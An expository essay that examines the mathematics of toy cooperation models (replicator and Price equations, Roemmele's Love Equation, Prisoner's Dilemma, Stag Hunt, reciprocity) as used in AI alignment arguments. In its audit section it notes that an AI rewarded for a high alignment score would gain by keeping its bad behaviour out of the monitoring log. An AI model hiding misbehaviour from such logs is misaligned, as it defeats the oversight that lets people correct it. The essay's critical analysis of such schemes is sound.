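# When toy dynamical models of cooperation mislead reasoning about AI alignment

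## Growth equations, replicator equations and the arguments built on them

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems whose objectives stay compatible with human values. A very capable system can still be badly aligned, because how well it reaches goals is separate from which goals it has. As Chassang (2026) notes in *Interactive Alignment*, researchers usually treat alignment as a property of a single system. Some writers instead consider a population of AI systems in which some kinds spread and others die out, often using a short equation from population biology. Some of them conclude that cooperative AI will outcompete selfish AI, while others conclude the opposite.

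A dynamical model is a rule for computing how a quantity, called the state variable, changes over time. A parameter is a quantity that the model uses but does not explain. In a model of a savings account, the balance is the state variable and the interest rate is a parameter. The model computes next year's balance but does not explain why the bank pays 3%. A toy model is a deliberately simplified mathematical model with few variables, built to isolate one mechanism. The term is not pejorative. Chassang, an economist at Princeton, calls his own game a "mouse model". In it, AI agents grow hops and barley, trade to brew beer, and choose how much beer to send to humans and how much to spend on expanding their farms.

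### The growth equation

Suppose a quantity $E$ changes at a rate proportional to its present size. The growth equation and its solution are

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = rE, \qquad E(t) = E(0)\,e^{rt}.$$

Dividing both sides by $E$ shows that the logarithm of $E$ changes at the constant rate $r$, and exponentiating gives the solution. If $r = 0.1$ per year, $E$ doubles about every 6.9 years ($\ln 2 / 0.1$), and if $r = -0.1$, it halves in the same time.

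Whether $E$ grows or shrinks depends only on the sign of $r$, a parameter that the modeler has to supply. A larger starting amount raises the curve but never turns decline into growth. If $r$ stays positive, $E$ eventually passes any limit, so at best the equation describes an early period, before space, money or customers run short.

### From amounts to shares

In this literature, a cooperator gives something up so that someone else benefits, and a defector takes such benefits without giving anything up. The number of cooperators can grow while their share of the population shrinks, as happens if cooperators increase by 5% a year and defectors by 8%. Arguments about which kind of AI will win are about shares, so they need an equation that tracks shares instead of numbers.

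Let $n_C$ and $n_D$ be the numbers of cooperators and defectors, and let each number follow a growth equation, with rates $f_C$ and $f_D$. These rates are the payoffs, or fitnesses: the numbers that decide how fast a type spreads. They may depend on the current mix of types. The share of cooperators is $x = n_C/(n_C+n_D)$, and the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{f_C n_C (n_C+n_D) - n_C (f_C n_C + f_D n_D)}{(n_C+n_D)^2} = \frac{n_C n_D\,(f_C - f_D)}{(n_C+n_D)^2}.$$

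Since $n_D/(n_C+n_D)$ is $1-x$, this is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(f_C - f_D).$$

That is the replicator equation for two types. For any number of types, it is $dx_i/dt = x_i(f_i - \bar f)$, where $x_i$ is type $i$'s share of the population, $f_i$ is its payoff and $\bar f$ is the population's average payoff. A type's share grows when its payoff is above the average. The textbook chapter *Replicator Dynamics* credits Taylor and Jonker with first presenting the equation formally, in 1978.

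The factor $x(1-x)$ is positive whenever both types are present and largest when they are equally common, so it affects the speed of change but not the direction, which depends on the sign of the payoff gap $f_C - f_D$. At $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, $x$ stays constant because a type with no members has no offspring.

The standard use of the equation carries assumptions that the algebra hides. *Density games* lists the usual ones: an infinitely large population, thorough mixing, so that everyone is equally likely to meet anyone, and a reproductive rate that the payoff from the game determines. The assumption about reproduction is the one that Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*, attack. They let each type also have a growth rate of its own, $r_C$ or $r_D$, which it would have with no game going on, and let the strength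 of interactions depend on how crowded the population is. The bracket with the payoff gap then becomes

$$\frac{r_C - r_D}{n_C+n_D} + f_C - f_D.$$

How the share changes now also depends on the total size of the population, unless the two growth rates are equal or the population grows without bound. In a bounded population with unequal rates, anyone who computes the share from the game alone can predict the wrong winner.

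### A one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma

Two players meet once. Each can pay a cost of 1 to give the other a benefit of 3, or do nothing.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a cooperator | 2 | −1 |
| Payoff to a defector | 3 | 0 |

In a well-mixed population with a share $x$ of cooperators, a cooperator gets on average $2x - (1-x) = 3x - 1$ and a defector gets $3x$. A cooperator therefore always gets 1 less than a defector, whatever the value of $x$, and the replicator equation becomes $dx/dt = -x(1-x)$. Under this equation, the logarithm of the odds $x/(1-x)$ falls by exactly 1 per unit of time. When the share of cooperators falls from 90% to 10%, the odds fall from 9 to 1/9, a factor of 81. This takes $\ln 81$, or about 4.4, time units.

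The benefit of 3 cancels out because cooperators and defectors meet the same partners and receive the same benefits, and differ only in the cost that cooperators bear. Cooperators would disappear just as fast if the benefit were 300. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) contains a version of this result for AI. In its model, aligned AI systems may sustain a larger or more capable human population, which may in turn help AI systems reproduce, but every AI lineage shares that benefit. Alignment gains an advantage only where people direct their help at aligned systems in particular, either by rewarding them enough extra to cover the cost of being aligned or by restoring them preferentially after a shock.

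The average payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma is $2x$, so it falls from 1.8 to 0.2 as cooperators go from 90% to 10% of the population. Selection makes the population worse off by the model's own measure. Doubling every payoff halves the 4.4 time units this takes. Converting those units into months or years would require measuring how quickly a higher payoff leads to more copies, and the game doesn't include such a measurement.

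Tarnita and Traulsen's objection applies here too. They take payoffs ranked as in a Prisoner's Dilemma and give cooperators a higher intrinsic growth rate. Once that rate is more than 25% above the defectors', the outcome changes to coexistence, even though the payoffs are the same.

### When offspring differ from their parents

The replicator equation also takes for granted that cooperators produce cooperators. George Price, a former chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London, found an equation without that restriction. In the form that Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives, it is

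$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z).$$

Here $z$ is any measurable trait, $\bar z$ is its average, and $w$ is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population's average number. $\Delta z$ is the average trait value of an individual's offspring minus the individual's own value. The covariance is the part of the change due to selection, and it is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The other term is the part due to transmission, which includes any change between parent and offspring.

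In a simple example of the Price equation, three individuals give away 6, 3 and 0 units of food and leave 1, 2 and 3 offspring respectively. The average gift is 3 and the average number of offspring is 2, so $w$, each individual's number of offspring divided by the average, is 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The covariance is the average of the products minus the product of the averages, (3 + 3 + 0)/3 − 1 × 3 = −1. If every offspring gives what its parent gave, the transmission term is zero and the average gift drops to 2. A direct count gives the same result, since one offspring giving 6, two giving 3 and three giving nothing make 12 units among six individuals. If each offspring instead gives 1 unit more than its parent did, perhaps because somebody taught it to, the transmission term is +1 and the average stays at 3, even though the most generous parent left the fewest offspring.

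The replicator equation is a special case of the Price equation that keeps the selection term and sets the transmission term to zero. If we score cooperators as $z = 1$ and defectors as $z = 0$, the covariance between payoff and trait is $x(1-x)(f_C - f_D)$, where $x$ is the fraction of cooperators and $f_C$ and $f_D$ are the payoffs to cooperators and defectors. Ignoring transmission is often a tolerable approximation for animals, but it seems much less accurate for a product that engineers revise between versions.

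In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) substitutes fitness for $z$. The selection part becomes the variance of fitness divided by average fitness, which cannot be negative, so average fitness never falls if copying is perfect and each type's fitness is fixed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, average fitness can fall because a type's fitness depends on the mix of types. AI systems that design their own successors may also produce descendants that have little in common with them. In Harris's model of that process, fitness need not rise, and without further assumptions it may even converge to zero.

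The Price equation is always true because it follows from the definitions of its terms, so it predicts nothing until someone supplies the offspring numbers and the differences between parents and offspring. Gardner reports that critics compare it to a footballer explaining that the team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. He replies that the equation is meant to define selection exactly, and that prediction takes a more mechanistic model with narrower assumptions. Price himself had become less enthusiastic about it by 1973. According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, he complained that it did not distinguish selection pressure from properties of the population. The three individuals illustrate this problem. Their covariance of −1 is a slope of −1/6 (the change in relative fitness per unit given away) times a variance of 6. Halving the spread of the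 gifts while keeping the slope the same shrinks the selection part to a quarter, even though each unit given away still reduces relative fitness by the same amount.

### Possibility, explanation and forecast

People use models like these to show that something is possible, to explain an observation, or to forecast and recommend. These three uses require very different amounts of evidence.

A claim that something is possible needs hardly any measurement. Biologists once explained why animals rarely fight to the death by saying that total war would be bad for the species. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and Price, whose paper Tarnita and Traulsen retell, described a game between animals that fight until serious injury and animals that back off. When an injury does more harm than the prize does good, neither type can take over, and the population settles at a mix. Selection on individuals could therefore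 produce restraint, whether or not restraint was good for the species. Maynard Smith and Price did not have to measure any animals to show this, because they claimed only that it could happen.

To explain an observation with a model, we have to show that the model's mechanism is the one at work. Some yeast cells make invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose (table sugar) into the glucose they prefer, and 99% of the glucose drifts off to other cells. If this were a Prisoner's Dilemma, the cells that make no invertase should take over, but the two kinds coexisted in the laboratory. Tarnita and Traulsen argue that an important reason is that the producers keep the remaining 1%, which gives them a substantial growth advantage when they are rare and sucrose is the only food. The Prisoner's Dilemma was a reasonable first guess, but measurements on real cells showed that one of its assumptions failed.

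A forecast requires fixing the model's parameters before the outcome is known, and the model should already have predicted other unseen cases correctly. A recommendation requires all of this, plus some reason to think that changing a parameter will change the outcome.

Arguments about AI can jump quickly from a possibility to a forecast or recommendation. *Our Principles*, a page from LEQ Dynamics, a company that builds AI agents, starts from Brian Roemmele's Love Equation, in which empathy grows exponentially as long as cooperation (C) is more rewarding than defection (D). It then derives a test for everything the company's agents do: "Does this action increase C - D?" More pessimistically, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks goes from the general point that selfish variants tend to out-reproduce altruistic ones to the forecast that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

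Either forecast might be right, but the mathematics can't settle which, because the sign of the payoff gap is an assumption. The same is true when the equation is left implicit. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* describes cooperation as a "convergent attractor", a state towards which complex adaptive systems move, and treats defection as the pathological exception. But whether cooperation is an attractor depends on the equation chosen, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the attractor is a population of defectors.

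"Cooperation" is also ambiguous in these arguments, because it leaves open who benefits. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators help other members of the population, and a population made up entirely of them does well. Chassang's aligned agents send beer to humans, who are not part of the reproducing population, so alignment slows expansion even in a group where every agent is aligned. A result about the first kind of cooperation therefore does not carry over to alignment without more work. Chassang is also more careful than most about using such models to forecast. He treats simulations with agents that run on language models as the ground truth, and uses the equations to decide which simulations are worth running.

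Anyone judging such an argument can start with the mathematics, which takes little work to check. They can solve the equation, separate its results from its author's assumptions, find the assumption that makes cooperation win or lose, and see whether the conclusion still holds when the dynamics change. They can then ask what reproduces among AI systems, what the copies inherit, and whether training follows a replicator equation at all. Next, the parameters need values estimated from observed behaviour, and preferably a link to something inside the network. The last step is to decide whether the model supports a possibility, an explanation or a forecast, because that depends on all the other answers.

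## Solving the equation and separating its conclusions from its premises

Brian Roemmele's Love Equation is short enough to check completely, and people already use it on AI systems. It reads

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = \beta\,(C - D)\,E.$$

$E$ stands for the amount of empathy, care or love in a system, $C$ for cooperation and $D$ for defection. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how strongly $E$ responds to the difference $C-D$. This is the growth equation with $r = \beta(C-D)$.

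### What Roemmele and his users claim

Roemmele, a technology writer and podcast host, says in *ReadMultiplex.com Podcast* that every deliberate act by any system capable of choice comes down to seeking to give or receive love, which he calls "the ultimate attractor in the phase space of intelligence". The episode notes link to a December 2025 article. According to its title, the equation solved the AI alignment problem one starry night in 1978, when Roemmele was thinking about alien intelligence.

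Roemmele also relies on the Love Equation in practice. For an experiment he calls a zero-human company, he gave an old MacBook and the scanned papers of a bankrupt firm to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and made the AI model Grok the company's chief executive. Some smaller models on his own machines regulate the others. He says that these smaller models use the Love Equation and that "I would trust my life to it", but adds that he has not yet fully audited what the systems have planned.

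*Affective Dynamics Framework (ADF)*, by the pseudonymous developer h8rt3rmin8r (2026), traces the equation to a 1978 manuscript by Roemmele about extraterrestrial emotions. By that account, the equation first concerned the survival of civilizations, specifically why we see no aliens and whether some obstacle stops nearly all intelligent life before it spreads. The company LEQ Dynamics also applies it to whole civilizations, claiming that none escapes the equation and survives. It writes that "There is no third option" and that a civilization dies where $C$ is below $D$.

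Users of the equation define $C$ and $D$ differently. For h8rt3rmin8r, they are the "frequency or payoff" of cooperative and adversarial interactions. LEQ Dynamics defines them as the average rewards from cooperating and from defecting, but its *Local Agent Swarm Infrastructure* uses $D$ for "destructive impulses". In the same population, $C - D$ can have opposite signs depending on whether the letters stand for frequencies or rewards.

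### The solution

If $\beta$, $C$ and $D$ stay constant, the growth equation's solution from the previous section becomes

$$E(t) = E(0)\,e^{\beta(C-D)t}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ per year, $C = 0.6$ and $D = 0.4$, the growth rate is 0.02 per year and $E$ doubles in about 35 years. If $C$ and $D$ are prescribed functions of time, the exponent becomes $\beta$ times the accumulated gap, $\int_0^t (C-D)\,ds$, and the rest of the solution stays the same.

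Since $\beta$ is positive, the solution grows exponentially if $C > D$ and decays exponentially if $C < D$. But $C$ and $D$ are parameters, and nothing in the equation makes one larger than the other. Anyone who uses it to conclude that love prevails has therefore assumed $C > D$ from the start, and someone could predict doom by assuming $C < D$ with equal justification.

The solution also has consequences that its users don't mention. If $E$ starts at zero it stays at zero, however large the benefits of cooperation, so a system built without any empathy never acquires any. This is a problem for a theory of how machines come to care about people, because the initial caring has to come from outside the model. A declining $E$ keeps halving but never reaches zero. The model has no variables for population or survival, so the claim that a civilization with low $E$ dies needs a second model that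 connects $E$ to survival.

h8rt3rmin8r describes the third case, $C = D$, as an unstable equilibrium from which "any perturbation pushes the system toward one attractor or the other". An equilibrium is a value of the state variable at which its rate of change is zero, and it is unstable if a small displacement from it grows. But when $C = D$, the equation becomes $dE/dt = 0$, so every value of $E$ is an equilibrium. If $E$ is moved from 5 to 6, it stays at 6 instead of returning to 5 or moving further away, which mathematicians call neutral stability. Miller (2025), who uses the equation to audit AI systems, correctly describes this case as "stasis" in *CRA Protocol Annex*.

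h8rt3rmin8r seems to have in mind a disturbance of $C$ or $D$. If $C$ rises slightly, $E$ does start to grow, but that change replaces one equation with another, and how fast $E$ then moves depends on how large the change was and whether it lasts. If $C$ drops back a day later, growth stops. $C = D$ would be an unstable equilibrium only if the gap between them were a state variable with its own rule that widened small differences, and the Love Equation contains no such rule.

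The same developer makes stronger criticisms of the formula, mainly that $E$ can grow without limit, which no real emotion does. The objection that the equation has no memory is only partly right, because the direction in which $E$ moves depends only on the present gap, but its level depends on all the past gaps. With $\beta = 0.01$ per day, a thousand days at a gap of 0.5 multiply $E$ by 148, and one more day at a gap of −1 reduces that factor to 147.

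To make AI agents with believable moods, h8rt3rmin8r proposes a replacement. For a single emotion, without the random noise and the influence of other emotions that the full version includes, it is

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = \beta S E\left(1 - \frac{E}{K}\right) - \lambda(E - B).$$

$K$ is a ceiling on $E$, $B$ is a resting level that the developer sets as part of the agent's personality, and $\lambda$ is the speed at which $E$ returns to $B$. $S$ replaces $C - D$ and sums up how friendly past conversations have been. When friendly and hostile signals cancel, $S = 0$ and $E$ returns to $B$ from any starting value, so $B$ is a stable equilibrium. This version prevents unlimited growth, but the mood of the conversation is still set outside the equation, and now the resting level is too.

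### As a training objective and as an audit

Some users want to train language models on the equation. The first step is to chop time into pieces:

$$E_{t+1} = E_t + \beta(C_t - D_t)E_t.$$

Next, a scorer, typically another program, has to rate each text or exchange for cooperation, $C_t$, and defection, $D_t$. If $\beta = 0.1$ and $C_t$ exceeds $D_t$ by a steady 0.5, $E$ grows by 5% a step and reaches 2.65 times its initial value after 20 steps. The arithmetic guarantees this exponential growth whatever the network has learned, so a developer who tests for it learns nothing about the network.

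Over a whole training run of $T$ steps the logarithm of $E$ changes by

$$\ln\frac{E_T}{E_0} = \sum_t \ln\bigl(1 + \beta(C_t - D_t)\bigr) \approx \beta\sum_t (C_t - D_t),$$

where the approximation is good as long as each step is small. Training a network to maximize $E$ is therefore nearly the same as training it to maximize its total score. The differential equation has dropped out, and the scorer does all the work. If the scorer mistakes flattery for cooperation, the network learns flattery and $E$ grows on schedule. LEQ Dynamics accepts the general point, since its second principle is that nobody can make $C$ exceed $D$ without being able to tell them apart.

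Training can change the scores if the scorer rates the network's own answers. But if it rates the training texts in advance, $E$ doesn't depend on the network's weights, so adjusting them can't raise it. The scores can then help to choose which texts go into training. Filtering data this way may be useful, but it doesn't require an equation.

Miller's monitoring scheme, part of what he calls the Containment Reflexion Audit, has a related problem. The audit keeps a permanent log of events. Benevolent prompts and approved philosophical texts count towards $C$, while denials, constraint failures and adversarial behaviour count towards $D$. Each audit computes $E$, the system's alignment, from this log alone. $E$ is therefore just a running total of the log in exponential form and can't serve as a check on it. Much of $C$ is also material that people fed into the system, which is weak evidence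 of how the system behaves.

Suppose a log holds 60 cooperative and 40 defective events, and $\beta = 1$ per audit. The gap is 0.2, and $E$ rises by 22% by the next audit. If the auditors had missed half of the defective events, the log would hold 60 cooperative and 20 defective events, the gap would be 0.5, and $E$ would rise by 65%, so careless recording makes the system look better aligned. Miller argues, sensibly, that a documented defective event is better than an undocumented one because it improves the records, but under the formula, documenting the event results in a lower $E$.

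He goes further and claims that the AI "becomes intrinsically motivated to maintain cooperative behavior", since its long-term viability depends on keeping $C$ above $D$. Computing a differential equation in an audit does not give the audited AI any motives. For that, the AI would need training or instructions that reward a high $E$. It would then gain as much from keeping its bad behaviour out of the log as from behaving well.

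Cyber Strategy Institute's *AI SAFE² Framework v2.1* uses the equation more modestly. The framework includes 11 governance files for OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers, where it can execute commands. One file sets green, yellow and red "alignment bands" based on the Love Equation, and another scores the agent's memory for $C$ and $D$. A band on $E$ needs thresholds, which the equation can't supply because the scale of $E$ is arbitrary. An operator who starts at 10 instead of 1 gets ten times the reading from the same history. A band on $C - D$ would at least have a natural boundary at zero. Besides the bands, the framework puts scanners and a gateway around the agent to stop harmful actions even if somebody has deceived it.

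### Letting the population set C and D

So far, $C$ and $D$ have been set from outside the model. The obvious fix is to let them depend on the population's behavior. The simplest case is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section, where a cooperator gives up 1 so that its partner gains 3, and the share $x$ of cooperators follows $dx/dt = -x(1-x)$.

Let $C$ and $D$ be the frequencies of cooperators and defectors, so that $C = x$ and $D = 1 - x$. With $\beta = 1$ and 90% cooperators at the start, the gap $C - D$ in the Love Equation is initially 0.8. Someone who treated that gap as fixed would forecast endless growth.

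The odds $x/(1-x)$ start at 9 and shrink as $9e^{-t}$, which gives $x = 9/(9+e^t)$. The gap is $C - D = 2x - 1$, so

$$\frac{d\ln E}{dt} = 2x - 1.$$

One could integrate this directly, but there is a shortcut. The product $x(1-x)$ changes at the same relative rate:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\bigl[x(1-x)\bigr] = \frac{1}{x}\frac{dx}{dt} - \frac{1}{1-x}\frac{dx}{dt} = -(1-x) + x = 2x - 1.$$

$E$ is therefore proportional to $x(1-x)$, which starts at $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. Hence

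$$\frac{E(t)}{E(0)} = \frac{x(1-x)}{0.09} = \frac{100\,e^t}{(9+e^t)^2}.$$

| Time | Share of cooperators | $C - D$ | $E$ relative to its start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 77% | 0.54 | 1.98 |
| ln 9 ≈ 2.20 | 50% | 0 | 2.78 |
| ln 81 ≈ 4.39 | 10% | −0.80 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.8% | −0.98 | 0.09 |

$E$ peaks when cooperators have fallen to half the population, because the gap changes sign there. It returns to its starting value at $t = \ln 81$ and continues to decay towards zero. The forecast with a fixed gap of 0.8 would have put $E$ at about 34 times its starting value at $t = \ln 81$.

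An auditor who watched only $E$ would see steady improvement for the first 2.2 time units, while cooperators fell from 90% to 50%. The rise is more misleading if the population starts with more cooperators. With 99% cooperators at the start, $E$ climbs to 25 times its initial value before it starts to fall. The quantity $x(1-x)$ is largest when the two types are equally common, so "empathy" in this model measures how mixed the population is. A larger $\beta$ doesn't help, since it raises the whole ratio to the power $\beta$. With $\beta = 2$, $E$ peaks at 7.7 times its initial value, and the peak and the return come at the same times as before.

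LEQ Dynamics defines $C$ and $D$ as average rewards, so $C = 3x - 1$ and $D = 3x$. The gap is then −1 for every $x$, and $E$ shrinks from the start. At $t = \ln 9$, $E$ is one ninth of its initial value, compared with 2.78 times its initial value under the frequency reading. The two answers differ by a factor of 25, even though the population, the game and the equation are the same.

A defender of the equation could fairly object that the influence runs only one way here. The population drives $E$, but surely more empathy should make people cooperate more. That is a reasonable thing to add. Suppose empathy makes cooperating more rewarding, so that the payoff gap rises from −1 to $kE - 1$, with $k$ a positive constant:

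$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(kE - 1), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = (2x-1)E.$$

If $E$ starts above $1/k$ and cooperators are in the majority, both $x$ and $E$ keep growing, and cooperation wins. If $k$ is tiny, the same starting values lead to the old collapse. The outcome now depends on the initial level of empathy and on $k$, which doesn't appear in the Love Equation. Solving for $E$ doesn't justify that link or its strength, which need a separate argument. It also doesn't show whether anyone can estimate these quantities or locate them in a network.

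### The formula as a summary or an ideal

This analysis may take the formula too literally. *The Love Equation*, a short commentary on Roemmele's formula, describes it as an "ethos declaration", a statement of values that others might join. Its main criticism is that there is no reliable way to challenge the formula. On that view, working out when $E$ peaks misses the formula's purpose.

The first of two versions of this defence treats the formula as a summary of a tendency. Where cooperation is more beneficial than defection, caring relationships tend to spread. That seems plausible, and h8rt3rmin8r says something close to it in calling the equation "directionally correct" for alignment. But this version doesn't support exponential growth, since any formula with the right sign would summarise the tendency equally well. Nor can anyone use it to work out which way a given society or AI system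 is heading without already knowing whether cooperation is more beneficial there.

In the second version the formula is an ideal, which LEQ Dynamics states as "Make C > D". The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't refute this ideal and, if anything, shows why somebody might want to intervene. But the ideal can't also be a mathematical filter that determines which civilizations live, or a reason to trust the models that regulate a zero-human company. People can fail to live up to an ideal, and so can AI systems instructed to follow it.

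The ideal is also incomplete as a guide to action. The company judges an action by whether it increases $C - D$, but an action can pass this test while $E$ keeps decaying, as when the gap moves from −3 to −2, or fail it while $E$ keeps growing, as when the gap moves from 5 to 4. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, closing the payoff gap means raising cooperators' payoff by at least 1 per encounter. The ideal doesn't address the practical questions of who would provide this extra payoff and how they would recognize a cooperator.

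### Cooperation as an attractor

Some arguments for cooperative AI use the equation's vocabulary without the equation. Examples include Roemmele's "ultimate attractor" and the "convergent attractor" of *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*. Because "attractor" has a definite meaning, such claims are easier to examine than they look.

A state space, or phase space, is the set of all conditions a system can be in, with one coordinate for each state variable. Given a rule for how the system moves through that space, an attractor is a state or set of states that the system approaches from all nearby starting points. Its basin of attraction is the set of all starting points that lead there. So anyone who calls cooperation an attractor should be able to say which variables make up the space, what rule determines how they change, and how large the basin is.

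"The phase space of intelligence" does not specify the coordinates. They could be the weights of a single network during training or the market shares of competing AI agents, and cooperation could be an attractor in either space without being one in the other.

For Roemmele's Love Equation, the space is the half-line of values $E \ge 0$. The only possible attractor is $E = 0$, the complete absence of love. It is an attractor when $C < D$, and its basin is then the whole half-line. When $C > D$ there is no attractor, because any positive $E$ grows without bound.

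With $x$ added as a second coordinate and the Prisoner's Dilemma as the rule, every starting population that includes defectors ends at $x = 0$ and $E = 0$. A population of pure cooperators avoids this, but it isn't an attractor, because even the smallest share of defectors starts the decline. If one individual in a million defects at the start, $E$ rises to about 250,000 times its initial value over almost 14 time units before it begins to fall. An observer who saw only that period could reasonably expect $E$ to keep growing.

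Other games do give cooperation a basin. Suppose two cooperators who meet get 4 each instead of 2, with the other payoffs unchanged. A cooperator's average payoff is then $5x - 1$, a defector's is still $3x$, and

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(2x-1).$$

Game theorists call a game with payoffs in this order a Stag Hunt. If more than 50% of the population cooperates at the start, the population moves towards full cooperation, and if less than 50% does, it moves towards none. With $C = x$ and $D = 1 - x$, the point $C = D$ is an unstable equilibrium, as h8rt3rmin8r claimed, because $C$ and $D$ are now part of the state. $E$ also behaves as Roemmele hoped. It is proportional to the odds $x/(1-x)$, so it grows without limit when $x$ starts above 1/2 and decays towards zero when $x$ starts below 1/2.

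All of this came from changing one number in the payoff table from 2 to 4. Anyone who calls cooperation an attractor has to explain what raises that payoff by 2 and why the population starts with more than 50% cooperators.

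## Finding the assumption that makes cooperation win

Raising one payoff from 2 to 4 turned a game that cooperators always lose into one they can win. Every model in which cooperation wins changes the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in some way like this, but the change is often harder to spot than a number in a payoff table. It may be in a remark about how long the players stay together or who lives near whom.

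A formula makes it easier to find. Let an act of help cost the giver $c$ and benefit the receiver by $b$, with $b > c$. Let $p_C$ be the chance that a cooperator's partner helps it, and $p_D$ the chance that a defector's partner does. The payoffs are $f_C = b\,p_C - c$ and $f_D = b\,p_D$, so

$$f_C - f_D = b\,(p_C - p_D) - c.$$

If partners meet at random and can't react to each other, cooperators and defectors have the same chance of receiving help, equal to the share $x$ of cooperators. Cooperators then do worse than defectors by $c$, the cost of helping. They gain ground only if their chance of receiving help exceeds that of defectors by more than $c/b$, where $b$ is the benefit of being helped. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the difference has to exceed one third. So a model in which cooperation wins must include an assumption that makes cooperators sufficiently more likely to receive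 help.

The exception is a model whose author has changed the game so that helping leaves the helper better off. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in a Tanner lecture on the evolution of social contracts, calls such a game the Prisoner's Delight and treats it as an easy problem of cooperation. AI systems may well face some easy problems, but anyone who uses such a model must then defend the claim that the problem is easy, and the mathematics adds little to that defence.

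### Repetition

Suppose the same two players meet again after each round with probability $w$. They play $1 + w + w^2 + \dots = 1/(1-w)$ rounds on average, or 10 if $w = 0.9$. A player can now react to what its partner did. The best-known strategy that does this is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move.

Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout. Against a constant defector, tit-for-tat loses $c$ in the first round and then stops helping. The total payoffs are therefore:

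| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to tit-for-tat | $(b-c)/(1-w)$ | $-c$ |
| Payoff to constant defection | $b$ | $0$ |

In a population of tit-for-tat players, a rare defector does worse than the others if

$$\frac{b-c}{1-w} > b, \qquad\text{which simplifies to}\qquad w > \frac{c}{b}.$$

With our usual numbers, the chance of another round, $w$, has to be above one third. At $w = 0.5$ the four payoffs are 4, −1, 3 and 0, the same as in the Stag Hunt. The unexplained extra 2 in that game could have come from playing, on average, one more round with the same partner.

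Resisting a few defectors is easier than displacing many of them. If a share $x$ of the population plays tit-for-tat and the rest always defect, tit-for-tat earns more when

$$x\,\frac{b-c}{1-w} - (1-x)\,c > x\,b, \qquad\text{or}\qquad x > \frac{c\,(1-w)}{w\,(b-c)}.$$

For a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, this threshold is $(1-w)/(2w)$. It is about 6% at $w = 0.9$ and 50% at $w = 0.5$, and it reaches 100% at $w = 1/3$, where tit-for-tat can no longer outperform defection.

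The threshold stays above zero no matter how long the players stay together. A lone tit-for-tat player among constant defectors loses 1 in the first round of each match and gets nothing back, so a population of constant defectors is also stable. Repetition can therefore sustain cooperation, but the model needs another assumption to explain how cooperation starts.

### Assortment

Assortment is the tendency of cooperators to meet other cooperators more often than chance would bring about. The simplest way to model it is to let each player meet its own type with probability $r$ and a random member of the population otherwise. A cooperator then has a cooperating partner with probability $r + (1-r)x$, and a defector with probability $(1-r)x$. The difference is $r$, whatever the value of $x$, so the replicator equation becomes

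$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(rb - c).$$

Cooperation spreads if $rb > c$. There is no threshold share, so cooperators can take over even if they are very rare at first. But this requires $r$ to be above one third, which is a lot of assortment.

A little assortment helps cooperation much more if players also meet repeatedly. Rare tit-for-tat players who meet each other with probability $r$ earn $r(b-c)/(1-w) - (1-r)c$, while the defectors around them earn nothing. At $w = 0.9$, this is positive once $r$ exceeds $1/21$, or about 5%. An argument that combines the two assumptions therefore needs only a fairly modest tendency for reciprocators to cluster for cooperation to start.

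For relatives, $r$ is the chance that they share a gene, and the condition is Hamilton's rule. Biologists dispute how general the rule is. Brothers have an $r$ of 1/2 and cousins 1/8, so at a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, selection favours helping a brother but not a cousin. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) presents this rule with four others, each derived from the same basic payoffs plus one mechanism.

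| Mechanism | What it adds | Condition | With $b=3$, $c=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | Relatedness $r$ | $r > c/b$ | $r > 1/3$ |
| Direct reciprocity | Chance $w$ of another round | $w > c/b$ | $w > 1/3$ |
| Indirect reciprocity | Chance $q$ of knowing a partner's reputation | $q > c/b$ | $q > 1/3$ |
| Network reciprocity | An average of $k$ neighbours each | $b/c > k$ | $k < 3$ |
| Group selection | $m$ groups of at most $n$ members | $b/c > 1 + n/m$ | $n < 2m$ |

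The conditions look similar, but meeting them has different effects. Under the rules for kin, networks and groups, cooperators beat defectors whatever their share of the population. Under direct and indirect reciprocity, the condition only ensures that cooperators can resist defectors once nearly everybody cooperates. The share that cooperators need to spread under indirect reciprocity is given by the formula above with $q$ in place of $w$. If people know half of their partners' reputations, half of the population must already be cooperating.

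Nowak doesn't claim that the list is complete. Other candidates include arbitrary labels by which cooperators recognize each other, and games that players can decline to enter. Each rule on the list contains a quantity that the one-shot game lacks, so someone who uses one of these rules to predict that AI systems will cooperate needs a reason to expect a particular value of that quantity.

### Axelrod's tournaments

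Much of the optimism about repetition goes back to two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organized around 1980. People submitted programs to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and each program played every other program, a copy of itself, and a program that chose at random. In each round, both players earned 3 points if they cooperated and 1 point if they defected. If only one defected, it earned 5 points and the other earned 0. The program with the highest average score won.

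Anatol Rapoport's tit-for-tat won Axelrod's first tournament, which had 14 entries. The second had 63, and Axelrod kept the length of the matches secret, because players who know which round is last can defect in it without facing retaliation. Tit-for-tat won again. Axelrod concluded that a good strategy never defects first, punishes defection, forgives, doesn't try to outscore its partner and is simple enough to understand.

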